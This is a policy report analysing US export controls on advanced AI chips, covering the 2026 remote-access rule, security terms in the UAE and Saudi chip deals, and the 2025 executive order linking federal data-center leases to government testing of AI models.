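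### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could often rent the best chips even when they could not buy them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centers there to serve customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The 2023 rule forbade unlicensed exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered renting out chips. BIS had also dropped the Diffusion Rule's restrictions on training models for foreign customers.

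The November 2026 rule addressed this practice directly. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the rule appeared days after Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to that scandal.

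The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this unusual credit as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

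### The threshold for serving restricted companies

Under the rule's main control, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, in any foreign country, that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

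TPP is, roughly, the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the conversion is:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP for each H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

TechCrunch puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA. That many chips would draw roughly one megawatt, about a thousandth of the power of the largest AI data center, but the threshold is still high enough to exempt most ordinary business customers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Renting that many chips abroad would now require a license.

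WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a license. But that rule limited the chips a buyer could receive, while the new threshold applies only to the computing power that restricted companies can use. A data center with 100,000 chips can stay below it by renting few of them to Chinese customers.

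An operator in Japan with 20,000 H100s could rent 500 to a Chinese retailer without a license, because they total about 7.9 million TPP. If it then rented 300 more to a Chinese carmaker, the total would rise to almost 12.7 million TPP and the operator would need a license. Moving the carmaker's work to a second building would not remove this requirement if the two sites share their workloads, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers." The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the hardware within Japan.

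An exception covers systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online retailers and social media companies. If the retailer used its 500 chips only for such a system, and the exporter reported the arrangement, they would need no license. The exception does not cover a system that generates new content, so a shopping chatbot would not qualify.

Data centers already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, or until about February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. An operator that misses the deadline may face limits on future exports. By keeping its Chinese customers, it could lose access to new chips for all its customers, so the threat is stronger than the income at stake might suggest.

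### What exporters must learn about customers

An exporter must now find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls any of them. If the data center does not explain this, BIS presumes that the exporter knows a license is needed, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters must also warn recipients that a later change of use may need approval, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

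The checks extend to customers' customers. If a Singaporean company rented chips in Japan to train a model for a company in Shanghai, those chips would count toward the threshold even though the data center had no Chinese customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may therefore have to ask customers how they use rented capacity, and that existing contracts may not require customers to answer.

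This restores some of the information that the October 2024 rule would have given the government through regular reports on the use of computing power, but companies now collect most of it from each other. Chip sellers and operators both want business, so they have reasons not to check their customers too closely. The presumption against silent data centers partly corrects for this, though it is less useful against a customer that hides its Chinese owners well.

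### Five new countries and an exemption for American companies

BIS added a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusual risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of what the chips are for or who rents them. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight also reports a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

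In the five countries, a recipient with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States needs no license if its supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS can defend the difference on security grounds, since it has more legal power over American companies and can punish them more easily. But the exemption depends on a company's nationality rather than its guards, staff vetting or tests, and it gives American companies a commercial advantage over local ones.

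The advantage has limits. American operators that serve restricted companies above the threshold are not exempt, according to WilmerHale. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president has spoken of restricting American companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

### What became of the earlier security conditions

The November rule removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and continued to apply US controls worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

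| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licenses for chips | Worldwide, with exceptions | Countries under the earlier controls, six more countries including the UAE, and data centers anywhere that serve restricted companies above the threshold |
| National quotas | For middle-tier countries | None |
| Control on model weights | For advanced closed models | None |
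| Data center security | Detailed standards for validated end users | No general standard, but checks on customers |

It is less certain whether the October 2024 validated end user program is still in effect. The Federal Register notice describes the rescission as undoing the Diffusion Rule's changes. Since that rule amended an existing program, undoing its changes could in principle restore the 2024 version. But Holland & Knight lists the data center authorization itself among the provisions BIS removed, without distinguishing the 2024 program from the later amendments. If the firm means both, operators can no longer accept inspections and security standards once in exchange for shipments without individual licenses.

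The end of the control on weights matters more to developers, because the export rules no longer make access to foreign sites depend on how well a developer protects its weights. BIS never enforced that condition, so there is no way to know how many developers would have improved their security because of it.

### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS has clear authority over chip exports, but its authority over the service of letting someone use chips is much less clear. It previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand its powers to cover such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale calls it notable that BIS acted without this change in the law, and considers it unclear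 whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

The rule regulates what happens to the hardware. BIS requires a license to send chips to a data center that serves restricted companies, and treats a later change in how the chips are used as a new transfer. The argument for this approach is strongest for new shipments, which are ordinary exports that BIS can license. It is weaker for a foreign operator that received its chips years ago and has since only signed a new customer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition a license for those operators would lift.

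BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already covered chips exported for a data center where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule in this way to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along. An operator that applies for a license under the 90-day provision might therefore give BIS evidence of an earlier violation, so operators have a reason to drop the customer quietly instead.

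Congress could settle the question of authority, but two other proposed chip bills, as introduced, would not make access to chips depend on how a developer tests its models. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern, but Congress left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

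### Deregulation and return, or a narrowing toward China

These two years can be read as deregulation followed by a partial return to regulation. BIS abandoned a worldwide system before it had a replacement, and for 18 months buyers in Southeast Asia imported chips that the old system would have capped. BIS then brought back license requirements for the countries where the problem had become most visible. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the November rule the most significant expansion of advanced-computing export controls so far under the Trump administration.

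Morrison Foerster sees more continuity, writing that BIS has expanded controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022 to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need for frontier models. The 2023 license requirement for those companies stayed in force throughout the gap. Even the January 2026 rule that opened the Chinese market to the H200 required checks on remote access, ten months before BIS applied a similar idea worldwide.

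The H200 sales are the main problem for this second reading, since a government concerned only with Chinese computing power would be unlikely to allow China to buy a chip as strong as the H100. The November rule also affects some companies with no obvious connection to China. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, which cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule's terms for manufacturers.

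The purposes of the conditions have nevertheless narrowed. The Diffusion Rule tried to keep chips from China, protect model weights from theft anywhere, and keep most frontier training in favored countries. Only the first clearly survives in the November rule. The focus on China better explains which controls came back, though deregulation better explains why they lapsed for so long.

### What a developer's safety practices count for

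Under the stated terms of the November rule, a developer gains nothing by testing its models, securing their weights or delaying a dangerous release. Whether it needs a license depends on where it is headquartered, who owns it and who its customers are. For example, an American company can put chips in Malaysia under the exemption without doing any safety testing, but a Malaysian developer has to apply for a license even if its safeguards are excellent.

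The rule comes closest to addressing a developer's conduct where the need for a license depends on who will receive a model. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a license may be required when someone uses rented chips abroad to train or supply models for restricted companies. BIS again cites the danger of weapons and cyberattacks, as it did in October 2024, but the rule requires nothing of a developer that supplies the same model only to customers in unrestricted countries.

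BIS could still ask for more, because it reviews license applications individually and can attach terms to the licenses. But in the five new countries, those terms would apply to foreign operators, while American companies, which include most of the leading frontier developers, need no license. BIS has more to offer American companies in places such as Saudi Arabia, where a company is not exempt from the license requirement just because its headquarters are American.

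## Security terms in the UAE and Saudi chip deals

BIS kept requiring licenses for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though not for those going to most other countries. Both governments wanted very large numbers of chips and needed US approval to get them, so the United States had leverage to ask for something in return. It negotiated the terms privately, deal by deal, and published few of them. In July 2026 it exempted the largest recipients in the UAE from licensing.

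### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments, in what they called a binding agreement on the secure and responsible development and use of AI. They did not release its text.

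Under the best-known term, which comes from press reports, G42 would remove equipment made by Huawei and other Chinese suppliers from its operations. This is the clearest sign in any of the Gulf deals that a recipient changed a practice to get American technology. G42's chief executive had already said in late 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, so American pressure had begun to work before Microsoft invested.

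It is harder to tell how complete the change was. In 2025, the State Department was still hinting at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

Much of the job of enforcing the assurances fell to Microsoft. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that the company could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. Microsoft had good reason to be strict, since a scandal could have led it to lose its own export licenses. But it also owned part of G42 and would have lost money by exposing a breach. BIS could impose a stronger sanction by refusing further chips.

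### The Abu Dhabi campus and the May 2025 agreements

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, just after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi he and the UAE's president announced a data center campus planned to reach 5 gigawatts, about four times what the largest AI data center drew in late 2026. The known terms come from official summaries and press reports:

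- **Diversion.** The UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and protect American technology from diversion (official summary).
- **Operation.** G42 would build the campus, and American companies would run data centers there and sell cloud services from them (official summary).
- **Matching investment.** The UAE would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE (official summary).
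- **Chips.** The UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies (press reports of a draft).

The matching term was potentially the most expensive. If the UAE completed all 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, it would have to pay for at least another 5 gigawatts in the United States. That would help American construction a lot, but it would not make the chips in Abu Dhabi more secure. The operating term served both American business and chip security, because it gave work to American cloud companies and put most of the chips under the control of firms subject to American courts.

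OpenAI, a frontier developer, was involved from the start. It and Oracle agreed to operate Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 would build on the campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, announced that it would acquire 600,000 chips over three years.

These were plans, and BIS still had to license the chips. The United States could therefore enforce the terms by holding back shipments until it was satisfied, without setting up a separate inspectorate.

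### The November 2025 approvals

Six months later, on November 19, 2025, Commerce gave the two Gulf companies their first large approvals, authorizing G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. BIS would monitor compliance, and it was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" when Commerce announced the approvals. BIS may have been explaining settled terms to the companies, or it may not have finished writing them.

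Even Mohammed Soliman, who supports the deals, found this too vague. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, he urged Commerce to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and operators would know what to build for. He wanted public standards on physical security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries. The November approvals may have borrowed from the Diffusion Rule's published standards, but outsiders cannot check.

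The quantities were small compared with the plans. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus. Just Security puts the power needed at 100 megawatts. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, so BIS could have used the gap as leverage by releasing more chips as the company proved it was keeping the first ones secure.

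According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly authorized chip sales to the UAE only after pressing the country to make good on its investment pledges. Security concerns elsewhere in the government also slowed the licenses, and members of Congress repeated warnings from intelligence agencies about the UAE's relations with China. But the investment pledge is the only specific term that Commerce reportedly held up chips to enforce. If the report is right, the United States enforced its industrial policy more visibly than its security conditions.

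Deliveries were slow even after the approvals. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, but G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026. BIS therefore had little time to learn how well G42 met its commitments before the government changed the rules.

### The UAE's move to Country Group A:5

Until July 10, 2026, the UAE was in Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which the United States uses for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missile technology. Being in D:4 also made it subject to the chip controls. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved it from both groups to A:5, the group for close partners.

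That change alone would have ended the license requirement for chips throughout the country, because BIS was not enforcing the requirement for destinations in A:5. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients, known as Supplement No. 8. Advanced computing hardware is license-free only for recipients on that list. Press coverage had described it as license-free for the UAE as a whole, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*.

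The list has three parts. The first is UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. The second is G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The third is eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI) and their subsidiaries.

G42 and Core42 hold their places on the list for only 270 days. If they have not become "U.S. companies," a term the rule does not define, by April 6, 2027, they must apply to stay. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but a company can have American owners and still keep its managers, servers and government customers in Abu Dhabi. Under a separate note in the rule, the two authorizations expire on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so becoming U.S. companies may not be enough unless BIS also acts.

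Other companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process undefined. BIS promises to consider a company's "compliance capabilities and track record," but sets no standard for guards, networks or staff.

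Under the October 2024 program, the Departments of Defense and Energy could each have blocked an applicant. They are among the offices most likely to object, but they have no stated role in approving companies for the UAE list. The new process is also faster.

The rule also states that BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an AI investment company in Abu Dhabi, for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. This is a promise about how BIS will use its discretion, and a license is still required. The rule gives no reason for singling out MGX and attaches no condition to the promise. The word "involving" is broad enough to cover projects in which MGX invests and another company receives the chips.

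Beyond chips, the rule lets UAE government agencies and the eight American companies obtain many military and dual-use goods without individual licenses, under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The companies can use it to import thermal cameras and other security equipment for their data centers. G42 and Core42 did not receive this exception. The rule also reduces some mandatory filings with the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

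BIS expected these changes to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and each one had given the government a chance to set terms.

### Who needs a license now

The November 2026 rule kept the UAE's arrangement. Holland & Knight describes the license requirement for the UAE as new, although the July rule shows that BIS was already enforcing one. Probably the earlier requirement rested partly on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so when BIS rescinded that, it had to name the UAE separately. Otherwise, the country's place in A:5 would have allowed the chips to be exported there without a license.

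Under the two rules, recipients in the UAE stand as follows:

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for advanced chips? |
| --- | --- |
| UAE government agencies and armed forces | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| The eight listed American companies and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, with a presumption of approval |
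| Any recipient whose data center serves restricted companies above the November threshold | Yes, decided case by case |

Legal 500 reports a presumption of approval for license applications from the UAE, which leaves MGX with little advantage over other unlisted companies. Applicants there will now usually get a license, so in practice being off the list means a wait, paperwork and any terms that BIS attaches.

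The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Suppose G42 imports 10,000 chips and later moves 2,000 of them to a building run by a state-owned oil company. The transfer would need a license because the oil company is not on the list. If G42 instead kept the chips and rented computing time to the oil company over a network, it would probably not need a license, because the hardware would stay with G42.

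The controls on particular uses and users still apply to those on the list. These include the worldwide remote-access control, so G42 would need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Just Security warned in July that ending the licenses had removed the limits on Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE. The November rule restored a limit of that kind, but not any site-security requirements in the individual licenses.

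Saudi Arabia got no such treatment, and Humain still needs a license. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for what the UAE received and doubts that the United States can keep favoring one partner.

### What the United States received

The administration presents the UAE's new status as recognition of an existing partnership. In the July rule, BIS notes that the United States designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and that the UAE supported American operations against Iran. BIS puts Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. It also calls the UAE a regional leader in export controls, and it keeps an export control officer there who works with local authorities to stop smuggling through the country's ports.

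Soliman argues on strategic grounds that the side with more computing power will win the competition between the United States and China. He says the Gulf can add capacity to the American side while serving customers in Asia and Africa from secure, approved sites. He expects emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives if the United States sets clear terms.

This is a good argument for selling chips to the Gulf, but a weaker one for selling them without conditions, because the standards he wants published would do much to make the sites secure. The administration's own reasons are similarly limited. A military partnership and a trillion dollars of existing investment may justify trusting the UAE, but they did not require it to do anything new.

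Critics ask what new obligation the United States obtained. Just Security finds no new security commitments in the July change and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. It recognizes one possible gain, which is that an American-owned G42 would be easier for the US government to oversee. According to the National Law Review article, BIS referred to Emirati commitments to protect sensitive technology when it announced the rule, so there may be promises that neither government has published. The criticism is therefore hard to prove or refute. Even strict terms can't reassure anyone outside the deal or serve as a model for the next one if they are secret.

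Secrecy is especially harmful here because of the Trump family's finances. Just Security reports that the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The purchase came before the November 2025 approvals.

The order of events does not show that the purchase influenced the licenses, and the administration had been promoting AI exports to many countries for its own reasons. But when a president's family has received money from the person who controls the recipient, the usual defense is to show that the recipient met the same standard as everyone else, which Commerce can't easily do while the standard is unpublished.

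As far as anyone knows, the security conditions in the chip deals were about theft and diversion, but the largest physical losses so far have come from air attacks in the war with Iran. Vetting staff and counting chips don't protect data centers from missiles. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since attacks in March when Iranian missiles hit its data centers in Bahrain again in July. A video from Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened the Stargate UAE campus.

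The war has also made the sites less valuable to developers. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months on average, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States, according to a model by two of the Just Security article's writers. To account for the war, they assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. A data center in the UAE would then probably earn less than one in the United States. These assumptions are guesses about an unfinished war, though the writers call them conservative. If they are roughly right, American developers have less reason to accept demanding terms for permission to build in the Gulf, even though G42 and Humain want the chips as much as ever.

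### Whether any term covered a developer's safety practices

The Microsoft agreement came closest to including safety terms. The companies described it as covering the responsible development of AI as well as its security. Responsible development could include testing models or restricting their uses, but the agreement's text is not public, and the terms reported in the press dealt with Chinese equipment and control of the technology. There is no public sign that Microsoft or its partner OpenAI tested a model differently or delayed a release because of the agreement.

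The May 2025 terms covered chip diversion, investment and who would run the data centers. Because OpenAI was an operator of Stargate UAE, the US government could have made the chip licenses depend on how OpenAI tested the models it planned to run there, but no published term did so. The November 2025 conditions applied to G42 and Humain, and Commerce described them as "security and reporting" requirements. The reporting could in principle have covered what customers did with the chips, which BIS had asked data centers to report in its October 2024 rule.

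The July 2026 rule is the most informative case because it dealt with frontier developers directly, not only through the operators they rent from. BIS listed OpenAI, Google, Meta and X.AI by name and gave them a benefit that other companies lack. BIS did not ask them for safety testing, protection of model weights or limits on release.

BIS did not explain how it chose the eight companies. Because the list includes Apple but not Anthropic, it seems more likely to reflect which companies had plans or influence in the Gulf than an intent to reward safety practices at the frontier.

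BIS could add a safety condition to a list of this kind with few new procedures. It could require each developer to show that it had tested its models for dangerous abilities, and remove any that stopped doing so. But only the two Emirati companies' approvals expire, and those companies are judged on whether they have become American. The eight American companies never have to apply for renewal, so BIS has no scheduled occasion to ask them for anything.

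## The January 2025 order that tied federal sites to safety and security

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which made cooperation with government testing of AI models a condition of access to federal land. The order directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease sites for frontier AI data centers and required lessees to sign an agreement with the Commerce Department on evaluating the models they kept there. Neither department appears to have signed a lease under the order before President Trump revoked it in July 2025.

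### What the order offered, and how quickly

The order, which appears as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) in the Federal Register, covered data centers able to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best of its time (section 3(m)). Biden (2025), in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, described them as gigawatt-scale and built entirely at private expense. The government was therefore offering companies time rather than money, on a very tight schedule:

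| Date | Step | Section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites | 4(a) |
| March 15, 2025 | Interior identifies nearby federal land for clean power plants | 4(b) |
| March 31, 2025 | Defense and Energy invite bids, due within 30 days | 4(e) |
| June 30, 2025 | The departments name the winners and finish the framework for leases | 4(g), 4(h) |
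| End of 2025 | Agencies issue all construction permits, if possible | 7(a) |
| January 1, 2026 | Construction begins | 4(h)(i) |
| December 31, 2027 | The data center runs at full capacity | 4(h)(i) |

A winning bidder would gain only the chance to apply for a lease and federal permits, but agencies would give its permits priority. They would assign staff to the environmental reviews, and the Department of Defense would prepare one general review of AI data centers that later reviews of individual sites could reuse (section 7(b)).

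To help lessees connect to the grid, Energy would ask utilities and grid operators where they had unused capacity and which approved power plants had not yet been built, then put lessees in touch with the owners (section 6(a)). Energy would also use its own powers to help plan, finance and build transmission lines (section 8(b)). None of this obliged a utility to connect a lessee sooner. *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, pointed out two gaps in the order. The order did not provide for coordination with the owners of local distribution grids, which states generally regulate, and did not speed up the many non-federal permits that transmission lines would probably need.

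Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on the order at the National Security Council, was more optimistic in *How to Build Compute in America*, an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He thought the Energy Department could sometimes avoid long state approvals by working with the companies that build short transmission lines. But he estimated that a transformer would take two and a half to three years to arrive. A developer that won a site and ordered one in July 2025 would have received it in 2028, after the order's date for full operation.

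### Why the drafters chose federal land

Della Rocca said the government chose federal land mainly for speed. He said the computing power that frontier models require was growing four- to fivefold a year, and training one would soon take gigawatts of electricity. Building on Defense and Energy sites would let a company bypass many of the state and local land-use permits that slow such projects. He acknowledged that it would add federal reviews, which the order directed agencies to expedite. He also thought companies could earn a large premium by bringing their models online six to twelve months earlier, which gives a rough idea of the value of what the government could offer in exchange.

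Biden gave a separate reason for the lease obligations, presenting them as a way to hold developers accountable. He also wanted the construction program to support clean energy, competition, workers and low electricity prices as well as national security. The order relies throughout on a landowner's ability to set such terms without new legislation, though the drafters don't mention this in their public statements.

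Tim Fist, a director at the think tank Institute for Progress who did not help draft the order, gave the clearest argument for the security terms. Protecting a model from a hostile government's hackers is difficult and expensive, so a company that pays for it may fall behind competitors that don't. If the government offers help only to companies that meet a security standard, that spending can make commercial sense. This works only if the help is worth more than the security costs, and a lessee would have had to pay for more than security under the order.

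### Duties that concerned the models

Section 4(h) listed ten terms for the departments to put in their leases. Two dealt directly with examining the models.

Section 4(h)(v) required owners and operators of frontier data centers to sign a memorandum of understanding with Commerce, acting through the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess national-security and other significant risks from AI models. It would cover any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, including one trained elsewhere and then moved there, but not models kept entirely off the site.

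Section 4(h)(vii) would also have required lessees to help the government use AI for national security, including by taking part in regular assessments of models developed on the site, where appropriate, and selling the government access for security work at market rates or better. The assessments could have revealed dangerous abilities, but the sales requirement was mainly a procurement term.

Neither term specified what would happen after a bad result. The order required developers to let the government test their models, but it set no level of danger at which they had to stop training, add safeguards or delay a release. A company could have cooperated fully with a test, learned that its model helped users make biological weapons, and released it without breaking any term in the order. The departments could have used their broad discretion to add such a limit, and the memorandum might have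 contained one.

The order also allowed different companies to own the data center, operate it and work there, so the company that signed the lease might not have been the developer. If a construction company leased a site in South Carolina and rented the finished building to OpenAI, the construction company would sign the memorandum, but it could not give the institute access to OpenAI's models unless its rental contract required OpenAI to cooperate. However, bidders had to describe their planned training, including work by partners (sections 4(e) and 4(g)(ii)), so the departments would probably have noticed the problem in time to make the developer sign too.

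Lessees also had to report who financed the site and the models on it, and exclude people or investors that the Defense or Energy Department objected to on national-security grounds (section 4(h)(vi)). This could have kept a hostile investor away from a model. As a matter of competition policy, lessees had to plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms (section 4(h)(viii)).

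### Duties on the building and its power supply

The remaining duties mostly concerned the site, its equipment and its electricity:

| Duty | What the lessee had to accept | Section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security, covering model weights as well as buildings and equipment | 4(h)(iv) |
| Clean power | Enough new clean generation to match the data center's use hour by hour | 4(h)(ii) |
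| Further clean energy | A search for resources such as geothermal power and long-duration storage at leased sites | 4(h)(ix) |
| Full costs | Environmental reviews, transmission, eventual removal of the facilities, and rent at fair market value | 4(h)(iii) |
| Domestic chips | An "appropriate share" of leading-edge chips made in the United States, or a plan to qualify such chips for use | 4(h)(x) |

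The security term came closest to bridging the two groups, because it covered model weights. Bidders had to propose rules for who could enter and handle materials (section 4(e)), but no lease term expressly required background checks on staff. Vetting would have depended on the standards NIST chose and on the departments' power to exclude individuals.

Clean power was probably the hardest term to meet. The lessee had to match its data center's power use with clean power at night as well as during the day, so even a solar farm that produced a full day's worth of electricity in daylight would need batteries or another clean source. The order counted nuclear power as clean, along with gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. Fist objected that companies could not install carbon capture in time, and Della Rocca himself did not expect new nuclear plants to help before the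 2030s. That left mainly solar power with storage, wind and established kinds of geothermal power for a site due to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Labor standards had less force in the order than Biden's summary suggested. The summary listed prevailing wages among the lease obligations, but the order made labor only a criterion for choosing among bidders (section 4(g)(viii)), alongside others such as safety measures and construction experience. A bidder's promise to pay prevailing wages would have become binding only if the department wrote it into the lease.

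### Who would have written and enforced the terms

The order instructed agencies and did not itself bind any developer. A company's duties would begin when it signed a lease or contract, and the Departments of Defense and Energy could leave out terms they considered beyond their authority or contrary to national defense, national security or the public interest.

The order split responsibility for the security standards among several agencies. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would identify existing standards for lessees to follow, after consulting Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The institute would also write new guidelines for securing frontier training. Defense would issue separate rules to protect computing hardware on its sites, using FedRAMP High standards, and Energy would impose essentially the same rules on its own land (section 4(i)).

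These hardware rules were not due until January 14, 2026, two weeks after construction was supposed to begin, and the order set no date for NIST's standards. Bids were due by the end of April 2025, but the framework for leases was not due until June 30. Companies would therefore have had to bid before they knew what the security terms would cost.

The order named penalties only for breaches of the hardware rules. For other breaches, the departments would have had to write remedies into each lease, such as a deadline to fix the problem, a payment or termination. Lessees would own their buildings, so terminating a lease would have meant a dispute over property worth billions of dollars, and the threat of smaller penalties would have been more believable.

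To enforce the evaluation term against a lessee that blocked a test, the institute in the Commerce Department would also have needed the landlord, either Defense or Energy, to agree to act. Outsiders could not have used the order to force either department to act, because it created no right enforceable against the government (section 11(c)).

### From Trump's support to revocation

Trump at first seemed likely to keep the order. When asked a week after the signing whether he would rescind it, he said "no, I wouldn't do that." Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that Trump wanted federal land opened to data centers. Republicans found that the order matched some of their goals, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025). OpenAI and other companies had urged the Biden administration to support huge investments in data centers and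 energy, according to Government Technology. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued for keeping the order because it would expand energy supply and shape how companies developed frontier models.

Most of the objections concerned energy and delay. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) counted a dozen mentions of "clean power" in the order and noted that it fit with climate policies Trump planned to revoke. Fist also complained that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions, applies automatically on federal land. A company that built there to avoid a county zoning board could still face a federal lawsuit. Della Rocca warned that such lawsuits can stop a project while the court decides.

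An environmental critic could object to the order's push for speed. Biden promised not to sacrifice clean air and water, but he also told agencies to make more use of categorical exclusions, the quickest form of environmental review (section 9(b)). The order partly answered this concern by favoring sites in areas without persistent air pollution problems and away from protected waters (section 4(a)).

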